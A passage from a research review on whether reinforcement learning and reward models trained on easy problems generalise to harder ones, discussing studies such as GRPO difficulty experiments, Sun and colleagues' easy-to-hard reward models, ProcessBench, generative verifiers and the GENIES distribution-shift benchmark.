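Much of the difference arises because a model trained with GRPO learns from a problem only when its sampled answers include both right and wrong ones. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on GSM8k, only about 4% of training steps on the easiest problems had such a mixture, compared with 34% on the hardest. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 started out much worse at GSM8k, so it still made mistakes on its easiest problems and could learn from them. It gained 36.5 points from training on the easiest problems and 40.3 from training on the hardest.

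The gains may be partly an artefact. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained 39 points on GSM8k, so it must have started below 61%, yet Chen and colleagues measured 83% for an older Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish answers within the length limit or to present them in a form that the program could read.

In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with smaller models. They first applied supervised fine-tuning to three Qwen2.5 models, then trained them with GRPO on MATH problems from either levels 1 to 3 or all five levels. They tested the models on all five levels.

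| Size | Accuracy after levels 1–3 | Accuracy after all levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5B | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3B | 46.9% | 47.0% |

Adding hard problems to the training set made the two smaller models worse and made no real difference to the largest. It reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy even on hard problems, from 29.0% to 24.9% at level 4 and from 14.9% to 12.5% at level 5. The easier training set's smaller size doesn't explain its advantage, because a random sample of the same size from all five levels gave worse results than the full set. Yadav and colleagues suggest that small models so rarely solve the hardest problems that training on them adds mostly noise.

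The two studies mean different things by "hard", which helps reconcile their results. The hardest problems in GSM8k are still grade-school maths, and models with 4 or 14 billion parameters can solve them some of the time. Level 5 of MATH consists of difficult competition problems, which a model with half a billion parameters will almost never solve. Both results fit the rule that a model learns most from problems it sometimes solves.

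Pikus and colleagues chose problems that were hard for the model, but nearly any adult could check the answers. Their advice to train on hard examples is therefore compatible with using only problems that people can label, provided that the model still gets some of them wrong.

Pikus and colleagues barely tested whether such training helps with problems that are also hard for people. They gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 eight attempts at each of 15 questions from the 2025 AIME. It solved five questions before training, five after training on the easiest GSM8k problems, and six after training on the hardest, a difference too small to be evidence either way.

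### What happens in larger models

On MATH, Yadav and colleagues found that the advantage of leaving out hard problems shrank as model size increased, from 2.8 points to 1.8 and then to nothing. They expect leaving out hard problems to hurt models with more than 70 billion parameters, which could make use of those problems, but they didn't test any model above 3 billion.

They also trained the three models on GSM8k and tested them on the MATH problems that have numerical answers. This is a larger jump in difficulty, and model size helped at first. Compared with training on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, training on GSM8k lowered the score by 5.8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, but raised it by 5.2 points at 1.5 billion and 3.7 points at 3 billion. The smallest model apparently needed training on MATH itself. GSM8k answers are all numerical, which may have given models trained on it an advantage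 on this test.

The results from Pikus and colleagues also hint at a benefit from scale. Training on the easiest GSM8k problems gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 about 10% of the gain it got from training on the hardest ones, and the 14-billion-parameter version about 21%. On the object task, this share rose from 6% to 14%, but the test had only 125 questions, so the gains from easy training were just one question and four questions. The type of model made a much bigger difference than its size. On GSM8k, the share was 40% for Phi-4, which is as large as the bigger Qwen3, and 91% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

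Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, which appears to be the comparison that used the largest models. Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables that affect one another with known probabilities. The easiest questions ask how likely one variable is to be "yes" if someone sets another to a given value. Harder ones ask the same when the other variable is observed rather than set. The hardest ask what would have happened if someone had set a variable differently, given what actually happened.

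Lu and colleagues trained a separate model on each kind of question and tested it on all three. Models did better on the kind they had trained on, but this advantage generally shrank as the models got larger. The 3-billion-parameter model could rarely do the calculations before training, and afterwards it stopped writing them out and guessed the answer. The 32-billion-parameter model was already fairly capable without any training on the task, and when it reasoned in writing it did better than a copy fine-tuned to give the answer directly.

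This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning generalises further in larger models, but the trend combines transfer from easy questions to hard ones with transfer from hard to easy, which Chen and colleagues found to be much easier. Lu and colleagues also trained the largest model for only a third as many steps as the others, so it had less opportunity to specialise in one kind of question.

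Increasing model size does not seem to reliably improve generalisation to problems from a different field. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared models of different sizes after reinforcement learning and found no clear trend towards better transfer with size. Several larger models transferred less well, possibly because they had adapted more closely to their training domains.

No published test of this kind appears to include models above 32 billion parameters, and the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than any in these studies. Yadav and colleagues found that small models learn little from hard problems because they always fail. For the strongest models, the main obstacle may instead be that they always solve the problems people can label, and so learn little from them. Easy problems would then stop being useful for reinforcement learning, even if what the models learnt from them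 generalised perfectly.

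## Reward models trained on easy mathematics and code

A policy that already solves every problem people can label might still improve by training on harder ones, if something can score its attempts. Sun and colleagues proposed scoring these attempts with a reward model trained only on easy problems.

The proposal is based on the idea that the ability to judge solutions transfers to harder problems better than the ability to produce them. This is a stronger claim than that judging is easier, because a judge could be more accurate than a solver at every level of difficulty and still lose accuracy as quickly as the solver does when problems get harder. To be useful, however, the reward model only has to stay accurate enough on hard problems to improve the policy's results on them.

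### Scoring answers and scoring steps

Sun and colleagues used Llemma, an open maths model with 7 or 34 billion parameters, and problems from the MATH dataset. At each size, they fine-tuned a policy on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 and trained reward models from the same base model. The test set, MATH500, has 238 easy problems (levels 1 to 3) and 262 hard ones (levels 4 and 5).

The outcome reward model learnt from 32 sampled solutions to each easy problem, each counted as correct if its final answer was right. The process reward model learnt from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked the individual steps of model-written solutions. A combined model learnt from both kinds of data.

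A process reward model gives each step of a solution a probability of being correct. Developers can combine these probabilities into one score for the solution by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. For steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, multiplying gives 0.405 and taking the lowest gives 0.5. To choose among solutions, Sun and colleagues multiplied the probabilities when using weighted voting and took the lowest when using best-of-n.

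The outcome and process models did about equally well at choosing solutions, and the combined model beat both. Sun and colleagues suggest that the outcome model had learnt to recognise faulty steps without step labels, because its judgements agreed more closely with the process model's than with the final-answer labels. If so, developers can get much of the benefit of step labels by checking only final answers, which costs far less. However, policies trained with the process model did slightly better than those trained with the outcome model, scoring 30.4% against 29.2% in one comparison and 34.0% against 31.2% in another.

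### A weighted vote

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes many solutions to the same problem, and the developer needs a rule for choosing one answer:

- Majority voting picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model.
- Best-of-n picks the solution with the highest score.
- Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

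In this invented example, a policy writes six solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 15.

| Final answer | Number of solutions | Scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.8, 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting picks 12, because half the solutions make the same mistake. Weighted voting picks 15. Best-of-n picks 20, because the reward model scored one bad solution too highly. One such error can decide the best-of-n answer, but it has less influence on a weighted vote when several solutions agree on the right answer.

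A Carnegie Mellon University team using weighted voting came second in a 2024 competition for AI maths systems, according to AIhub's *CMU math team's innovative approach secures 2nd place at the AIMO prize* (2024). But a voting rule can only pick an answer that appears in at least one of the solutions, so these methods help only with problems that the policy sometimes solves.

### Four pairings of policy and reward model

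With 34 billion parameters in both the policy and the reward model, weighted voting over 1,024 solutions solved 52.5% of MATH500, and majority voting solved 46.5%. At 7 billion parameters, the figures were 42.7% and 37.1%.

Sun and colleagues also paired each policy with the reward model of the other size. The table gives accuracy on the hard problems alone, again with 1,024 solutions per problem and the combined reward model.

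| Policy | Reward model | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b | 7b | 19.2% | 24.1% | 19.9% |
| 7b | 34b | 19.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| 34b | 7b | 26.4% | 30.7% | 24.4% |
| 34b | 34b | 26.4% | 32.6% | 27.0% |

The reward models were trained only on easy problems, but weighted voting still outperformed majority voting in all four pairings of reward model and policy. This was true even when the 7b reward model was paired with the 34b policy, which is encouraging if evaluators will always be weaker than the models they evaluate.

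The larger reward model was better at judging hard problems. It raised weighted-voting accuracy by 3.7 points more than the smaller one did with the 7b policy (about ten problems) and by 1.9 points more with the 34b policy (about five). Policy size mattered more. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points when both models grew from 7b to 34b, but majority voting, which uses no reward model, improved by 7.2 points with the larger policy.

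Best-of-n depended much more on the quality of the reward model. With the 34b policy and the 7b reward model, it did worse than majority voting on both easy and hard problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that choosing the top score from so many solutions may favour those that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly, a form of overoptimisation.

### Where the gains from reinforcement learning fell

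The 7b model's headline result, 34.0% on MATH500, comes from using the reward model to train the policy. Sun and colleagues emphasise that this required human supervision only on easy problems. The previous best result they cite for a policy trained with reinforcement learning was 33.0%, which used training data from all five difficulty levels.

They used two main training methods. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes solutions during training and learns from their scores. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which they repeated for several rounds, the policy learns from pairs of solutions in which one scored higher than the other. The policies in the table were first trained on MetaMath, a set of solutions written by ChatGPT. The process reward model was trained on Math-Shepherd, in which the label for each step comes from an automatic method instead of a person.

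| Method | Problems used in reinforcement learning | Source of reward | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | None | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO | Levels 1–3 | Known answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO | All levels | Known answers at all levels | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |
| PPO | All levels | Reward model, plus known answers at levels 1–3 | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
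| DPO | Levels 1–3 | Reward model and known answers | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO | All levels | Reward model, plus known answers at levels 1–3 | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

The best policies solved 26 more problems than fine-tuning alone, but 23 of those problems were easy. On the 262 hard problems, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of three problems that could easily be noise.

The two DPO results are worse for the proposal. DPO reached 34.0% without using any hard problems in reinforcement learning. Adding hard problems, scored only by the reward model, cut accuracy at levels 4 and 5 from 16.0% to 10.7%, or by 14 problems. The reward model's scores may not be the main cause, though, because DPO still reached only 12.2% at those levels when Sun and colleagues also gave it the known answers to the hard problems. Hard problems may be poor training material for a policy this weak, as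 Yadav and colleagues found with even smaller models.

The results on PRM800K are a little better. PPO with the reward model raised accuracy at levels 4 and 5 from 12.2% to 14.9%, a gain of seven problems, but PPO on easy problems with known answers had already gained five of the seven. Accuracy on easy problems rose from 28.2% to 45.4%. These experiments show that a reward model can help train a policy on easy problems, but they provide little evidence about whether it can replace human judgement on hard ones. The voting results are much better evidence on that question.

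### The same test with code

Sun and colleagues repeated the voting experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels: introductory, interview and competition. They used the introductory problems to fine-tune Code Llama and to train an outcome reward model of the same size. For each test problem, the reward model then picked the program it rated highest out of 16. The table compares this with greedy decoding, in which the fine-tuned Code Llama writes one program by always choosing the most likely next token. Scores are the average share of a problem's tests that the chosen program passes.

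| Level | Problems | 7b, greedy | 7b, best of 16 | 34b, greedy | 34b, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 100 | 26.8% | 29.7% | 33.9% | 45.9% |
| Interview | 300 | 14.1% | 16.3% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| Competition | 100 | 9.5% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| All | 500 | 15.7% | 18.0% | 20.1% | 26.6% |

The overall gain was nearly three times as large at 34b (6.5 points) as at 7b (2.3 points), but the gain on competition problems was no larger at 34b (1.5 points) than at 7b (1.8 points).

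A stronger policy can produce a larger gain even if the reward model is no better, because it gives the reward model more good programs to choose from. The stricter measure, which counts only programs that pass every test, helps to separate the two effects. On the 400 interview and competition problems, the 7b policy wrote at least one fully correct program for about 34 problems, and best-of-16 chose a correct one for 18. For the 34b policy, the numbers were about 63 and 35. So when there was a correct program to choose, the reward model chose one a little over half the time at both sizes. If the 34b reward model had been better at picking correct programs, its rate should have been higher, since more of the programs it chose from were correct.

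When the policy and the reward model grow together, the final score rises, but it doesn't show how much the reward model contributed. The four pairings in the maths experiment avoid this problem and show a benefit from a larger reward model, but two sizes are too few to establish a scaling law. They fit a straight line, a curve that is about to flatten and a curve that is about to steepen equally well, and those give very different predictions for a model with a trillion parameters. A scaling law would need one fixed policy, reward models at five or more sizes over a much wider range than 7b to 34b, and a check that the curve predicts the next size up.

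### Whether judging transfers better than solving

Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalise from easy to hard better than generators, on the grounds that weighted voting has a bigger advantage over majority voting on hard problems. The advantage is bigger in relative terms. With both models at 7b, weighted voting solved 26% more hard problems than majority voting and 11% more easy ones. In percentage points, however, the gain was smaller on hard problems (4.9) than on easy ones (6.4). At 34b the gains were about equal, at 6.2 points on hard problems and 5.9 on easy ones.

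Neither comparison really tests the claim, because the voting experiments did not include a reward model trained on hard problems.

Sun and colleagues did run this comparison for 7b policies, and the policies lost very little:

| Levels used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on levels 4–5, PRM800K | Accuracy on levels 4–5, MetaMath |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| 4–5 | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| All | 9.9% | 13.7% |

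Policies trained only on easy problems scored within two problems of those trained on hard ones. They did poorly on hard problems, but training on hard data would not have helped much. A reward model probably could not transfer much better than this.

Some theory supports the more modest idea that a model can learn to judge answers without learning to solve problems. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can be a reliable verifier even if training raises the probability it gives to correct answers by no more than a constant factor. A model that almost never produced a correct answer before training could therefore learn to judge answers well and still almost never produce a correct one. Experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model also support the idea. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and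 return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find.

Experts who checked solutions to olympiad mathematics problems found this not much easier than knowing how to solve the problems. For *ProcessBench*, a test of error-finding, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics to find the first mistake in model-written solutions. The annotators did not have to solve the problems themselves, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to, so Zheng and colleagues had to give them reference solutions. Even then, on the faulty solutions kept from the hardest set of problems, the first three annotators agreed only 48% of the time, compared with 67% on grade-school problems. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because too few annotators agreed.

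### Finding mistakes in olympiad solutions

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two of which go up to olympiad level. The task is to identify the first faulty step in a solution or report that there isn't one. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that marks every solution as sound gets zero.

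Zheng and colleagues found that most process reward models available in 2024 did badly beyond GSM8K and MATH. The table shows several of these models, along with later ones whose scores come from *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
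| Skywork | 1.5B | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Skywork | 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math trained on PRM800K | 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| StepWiser | 1.5B | 46.9 | 43.4 | 26.3 | 28.4 |
| StepWiser | 7B | 72.4 | 68.3 | 54.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |

Zheng and colleagues blame how developers labelled the training data. Math-Shepherd rates a step by how often a model continuing from it reaches the correct final answer. This works if correct answers come from sound reasoning, but on hard problems they often come from faulty reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Checking only final answers, whether in reinforcement learning or in training an outcome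 reward model, would therefore reward a lot of bad reasoning on the hardest problems.

The reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained themselves supports this explanation. It learnt from the human step labels in PRM800K, which are all for MATH problems, and kept much more of its accuracy on olympiad problems than the Skywork models did. Of the results in the table, this is the closest to a test of easy-to-hard generalisation, but the model's score still fell from 62.6 on MATH to 44.3 on Omni-MATH.

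Automatic labels can still be useful, however. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-Math-PRM among the models trained on automatically labelled data, with about 1.5 million examples compared with 445,000 for Math-Shepherd. Its 7B version scored 66.3 on Omni-MATH, so the poor transfer that Zheng and colleagues found was partly due to the reward models of the time. More data, better filtering or harder training problems could each explain the improvement.

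Three families in the table come in two sizes. In all three, the larger model was better at finding mistakes at every level of difficulty, but the drop from GSM8K to Omni-MATH did not shrink. It stayed at 16 points for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM from 7B to 72B, went from 19 to 20 for StepWiser, and grew from 40 to 50 for Skywork. The Skywork figures may exaggerate the drop, because Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off between correct and faulty steps that worked best on GSM8K. The developers of these models did not restrict their training to easy problems, so the comparison shows how difficulty affects reward models of different sizes but does not directly test how well they generalise from easy problems to hard ones.

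Larger general-purpose language models also did better when Zheng and colleagues simply asked them to find the mistake. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5 scored 27.4 at 7B and 52.2 at 72B. Reasoning models scored higher still, with QwQ-32B-Preview at 61.3, compared with 38.3 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 of the same size, and OpenAI's o1-mini at 82.4.

### Verifiers that reason before they score

An ordinary reward model reads a solution and outputs a number without writing out any reasoning. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to write a check of the solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks.

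In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution treats $10 as the full price of both services, so its answer is $8 instead of $16. An ordinary reward model scored this solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier recalculated the price, found the mistake and scored the solution 0.0015.

Zhang and colleagues trained the verifiers only on GSM8K, using example checks written by a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had been given a correct solution. They then used the verifiers to choose among 32 Gemini 1.0 Pro solutions to each problem in MATH500, which is much harder. Accuracy rose from 28% for a single solution to 44.6%. The jump in difficulty from GSM8K to MATH500 is wider than the one from level 3 to level 4 of MATH.

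They also tested the verifiers on four maths subjects from MMLU.

| Subject | Single solution | Ordinary reward model | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The advantage of reasoning first grows with difficulty, from half a point to 3.5 points, although the two hardest subjects have only about a hundred questions each. Much of the improvement over a single solution may come from having 32 solutions to choose from. This comparison doesn't include majority voting, which would show how much. Zhang and colleagues did include it on MATH500, where the generative verifier outperformed it.

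Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters on GSM8K and tested them on MATH. They kept the policy the same while changing the verifier, which makes their experiment much more informative about scale than the one by Sun and colleagues. Larger verifiers were better at classifying solutions and at choosing among them, and this held for both generative verifiers and ordinary reward models. The 9-billion-parameter model belongs to a newer generation (Gemma 2 instead of Gemma), so only the comparison between 2 and 7 billion parameters isolates the effect of size.

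Training on easy problems added to the abilities the models already had. The small Gemma verifiers, which had this training, did better than Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that judged solutions without it.

### Judging programs that are nearly right

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) is one of the most direct tests of how a reward model's easy-to-hard generalisation changes with size. Each verifier read a list of two to five programs for the same problem and had to pick the only correct one without running any of them. Every wrong program failed at least half of its tests in the easy lists and passed 70% to 90% of them in the hard lists. The verifiers were trained by reinforcement learning on easy lists only, then tested on new problems.

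| Verifier | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning, easy lists | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Long reasoning, hard lists | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| Short reasoning, hard lists | 31.2% | 38.6% | 44.2% |

Random guessing would get 32.1% right. Venkatkrishna and colleagues stress that accuracy dropped on the hard lists at every size, and the drop of about 21 points at 14B is large. But the smallest verifier scored only a little above guessing to begin with, so its accuracy couldn't fall far. The 1.5B and 7B verifiers each kept about half of their advantage over guessing on hard lists, and the 14B verifier kept 62%. This is some evidence that transfer itself improves with scale, though the improvement appears only between 7B and 14B. Nobody trained a verifier on hard lists, so the best achievable score at each size is unknown.

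Long reasoning helped larger verifiers more, adding about 10 points on the hard lists at 1.5B and 23 points at 14B. The short-reasoning verifiers started from a different version of Qwen2.5, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

Ranking all the programs is also harder than picking the best one, and the full ranking matters when the verifier supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. The 14B verifier's rankings scored 0.60 on easy lists and 0.31 on hard ones, where 0 means a useless ranking and 1 a perfect one. When the programs came from stronger models than those in its training data, its accuracy at picking the right one fell by only about four points.

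These lists are hard because the wrong programs are nearly correct, even if the programming problems themselves are easy. This kind of difficulty may be more relevant to supervising a capable policy, whose mistakes are likely to be subtle.

### How much a larger judge adds

Larger models can be better at judging solutions even before they are trained on easy problems. *AgentV-RL* (2026) tested Qwen3 models as verifiers without any task-specific training. When they picked the best of 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, accuracy was 62.2% with a verifier of 0.6 billion parameters, 68.0% with 1.7 billion and 79.0% with 4 billion. On questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, it rose from 43.1% to 57.4%. Some of the gains from size in the other studies probably come from this existing ability.

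The gains from larger reward models can also level off. *LongR* (2026) used Qwen3 models as verifiers, which supplied rewards for training a policy to answer questions about long documents. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the average score was 34.6 with a 1.7-billion-parameter verifier, 36.2 with 4 billion and 36.8 with 32 billion. The first increase in verifier size, a little over twofold, added 1.6 points, while the next, eightfold, added 0.6. This was not an easy-to-hard test, and gains might continue to larger sizes if the judging task were harder.

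*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer than the 34.0% result to what Sun and colleagues had hoped to get from reinforcement learning. A language model learnt from problems with checkable answers, then served as the reward model for problems whose answers a simple program can't reliably compare. The table gives the trained policy's test score.

| Source of reward | Trained on easy-to-verify problems | Trained on hard-to-verify problems |
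|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check of the answer | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Language model as reward model | 41.2 | 43.4 |

With the rule-based check, switching to hard-to-verify problems made the policy worse, because the check gave less accurate rewards. With the language model as judge, the switch made the policy better, even though the judge had no reference answers for those problems. The problems were hard to verify because of the form of their answers, such as a long formula that can be written in many equivalent ways, but people could still have marked the answers. The experiment therefore shows a reward model replacing a weak automatic check, which is easier than replacing human judgement on problems beyond people's ability.

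## Reward models tested on new domains and misleading cases

A solution to a maths problem is right or wrong at any difficulty, but reward models for general assistants have to judge many kinds of answers. The answer that follows an instruction usually also sounds helpful, matches common opinion and reads like ordinary text. A reward model trained on easy examples could learn to reward any of these traits, and an ordinary test would not show which one it had learned.

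Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built tests that separate them. They trained reward models to pick the better of two responses to an instruction, using about 650 pairs from one dataset (the source), then tested them on a different dataset (the target). They did this for 69 such distribution shifts. Six of the shifts go from easy to hard tasks, in general instructions, school science, maths, programming, logic puzzles about ranking objects, and Raven's matrices (finding the missing piece of a pattern). They judged a task's difficulty for humans, based on how many English speakers could evaluate it.

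### Elicitation

Clymer and colleagues wanted to distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one whose training failed to bring it out. Their main measure is

elicitation = accuracy after source training / best accuracy reached with target data

The denominator, a rough estimate of the model's capability, is the highest score that any of several training methods achieved with up to 650 target examples.

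For example, they trained a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama-2, on programming and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It chose the better response 58.8% of the time, and the best accuracy with target data was 93.9%, so elicitation was 58.8 / 93.9, or 63%. Guessing between the two responses would be right 50% of the time, which is already an elicitation of 53%.

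A second measure, differential elicitation, subtracts the zero-shot score before dividing. The zero-shot baseline picks the response whose tokens have the higher average log-probability under the pretrained model. On TruthfulQA this baseline was right only 40.7% of the time, so differential elicitation was (58.8 − 40.7) / 93.9, or 19%. The supervision gap recovered has the same numerator but divides by 93.9 − 40.7, which gives 34%.

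### Extreme shifts and probing shifts

Clymer and colleagues use the term "extreme shifts" for those that change the subject, language, format or difficulty of the task but aren't designed to catch a particular mistake. Models often transferred well across these shifts. After training on Python problems, the 30-billion-parameter model reached 87% elicitation on US history questions and 96% on problems in a version of Python with altered rules. Training on easy Raven puzzles gave about 75% on much harder ones, roughly halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

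Some easy-to-hard pairs had weaker results. After training on easy programming problems, the model did slightly worse on hard ones than the likelier-text rule, with a differential elicitation of −6%. Differential elicitation for general instructions was 18%.

Probing shifts test whether the model has learnt to reward following instructions or something that usually accompanies it. In one, the instruction forbids something, such as answering in capital letters, but mentions that anyone who did it would receive $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response that disobeyed. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

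The table shows some results for the 30-billion-parameter model when training on an ordinary subject was followed by a probing test.

| Trained on | Tested on | Likelier-text rule | After source training | Best with target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 13.8% | 12.4% | 100% |
| Raven puzzles | Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 36.8% | 13.2% | 100% |
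| Programming | Requests for wrong answers to science questions | 18.4% | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| Maths | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 48.3% | 45.6% | 91.9% |
| Raven puzzles | Invitations to repeat a user's mistake | 51.6% | 94.4% | 96.8% |

The same model could do nearly all of these tasks after training on them (last column), so lack of ability is not the main explanation for the failures. The last row is an exception to the general pattern and shows how hard it is to predict which flaws a given training set will produce.

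Some flaws were easier to fix than others. When Clymer and colleagues replaced six of the 650 training examples with examples from the target distribution, the model's behaviour on several distribution shifts changed completely. But a model trained mostly on pairs in which the better response was shorter kept preferring short responses even when the better response was longer in 10% of the pairs. Developers can write corrective examples for easy tasks, which people can label, but only for flaws they have already thought of.

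### A preference for likely text

The reward models tended to do better on tests where the rule of picking the likelier text also did well, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two accuracies. They agreed with this rule on 70% of target examples but picked the correct response on only 66%. The 30-billion-parameter model would therefore have scored higher if it had been graded on picking the likelier text.

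This is surprising because a reward model starts with a randomly initialised output layer. It has no built-in tendency to score likely text highly, and swapping the "good" and "bad" labels in training would reverse its rankings.

One explanation is that models learnt to favour likelier responses as a shortcut, because these were usually better in the training data. There are more ways to get an answer wrong than right, so wrong answers tend to be less predictable. In the source data for extreme shifts, the likelier response was the better one 78% of the time. If models had simply learnt this shortcut, those trained on data where it worked best should have relied on it most, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2).

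They suggest instead that traits common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable manner, are more prominent inside the model and so easier for training to pick up. They call their evidence for this weak, but a later study found something similar. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Ten leading reward models differed in the same way, as did the word probabilities of the pretrained models they were built on.

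Christian and colleagues also compared 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each word by

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and the gap grew with the size of either model, with one exception. The formula gives more weight to probable words, so the gap would also grow if larger models were just more confident in their favourite answer. Either way, a larger base model doesn't bring a reward model closer to neutral.

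### From 3 to 30 billion parameters

Clymer and colleagues tested the effect of size using OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion. Larger models transferred better across extreme shifts and outperformed the likelier-text rule by more, but they transferred no better on average across probing shifts.

Larger reward models' mistakes overlapped more with those of the likelier-text rule, even though the widening gap on extreme shifts might suggest that larger models depend less on likely text. Overlap is the number of examples that both the model and the rule got wrong, divided by the number that at least one got wrong. If the mistakes were unrelated, this share would fall as accuracy rose. For example, two unrelated judges who are each wrong 40% of the time overlap on 25% of their combined mistakes, while two who are each wrong 30% of the time overlap on only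 18%.

A reward model's score on a hard test can rise with scale even if its underlying flaw remains. Suppose, as an invented example, that a small and a large reward model have both learnt to prefer the typical-looking good answer. The small model picks that answer 70% of the time and the large one 90%. On a hard test where the typical-looking answer is correct in 95% of cases, the small model scores 68% and the large one 86%. The large model scores higher because it applies the same flawed rule more consistently, so in the 5% of cases where the typical-looking answer is wrong, it is right only 10% of the time, compared with 30% for the small model.

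To expose this flaw, a test has to include cases where the two rules disagree. More hard questions of the same kind would not be enough, because the rules would still agree on nearly all of them. The cases where they disagree can be easy to judge, such as whether a response obeyed an instruction not to use capital letters.

Small models may be good enough to find many such flaws. Across the 69 shifts, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy correlated at 0.74 with the 30-billion-parameter model's, and the 13-billion-parameter model's correlated at 0.95. However, the four sizes span only a factor of ten, and all the models date from 2023. Clymer and colleagues did not report a separate scaling trend for the six easy-to-hard pairs.

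### Reading internal representations

If a model internally represents whether a response follows the instruction, reading that representation directly might work better than fine-tuning. The most successful method of this type was Mass Mean Shift, which averages the model's activations over good responses and over bad ones, and treats the difference between the averages as a direction representing "good". It then prefers the response whose activations lie further in that direction.

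Clymer and colleagues compared methods on 15 shifts, which they chose partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them. Mass Mean Shift had an average differential elicitation of 12%, compared with 4% for fine-tuning. The maximum possible was about 48%, so Mass Mean Shift recovered roughly a quarter of the possible gain and fine-tuning roughly a twelfth. Fine-tuning did better when training and test data came from the same dataset (94% accuracy against 86%), so a developer who checked only familiar data would have chosen the method that did worse on the shifts.

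Even Mass Mean Shift did little or no better than guessing on 6 of the 15 shifts, and some of its larger gains are less impressive than they seem. When the better response was always shorter in training and always longer in the test, Mass Mean Shift had a differential elicitation of 63%, while fine-tuning gained nothing. But the likelier-text rule did so badly on this test that random guessing would have gained 52%. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer preferring the wrong response rather than from recognising the right one.

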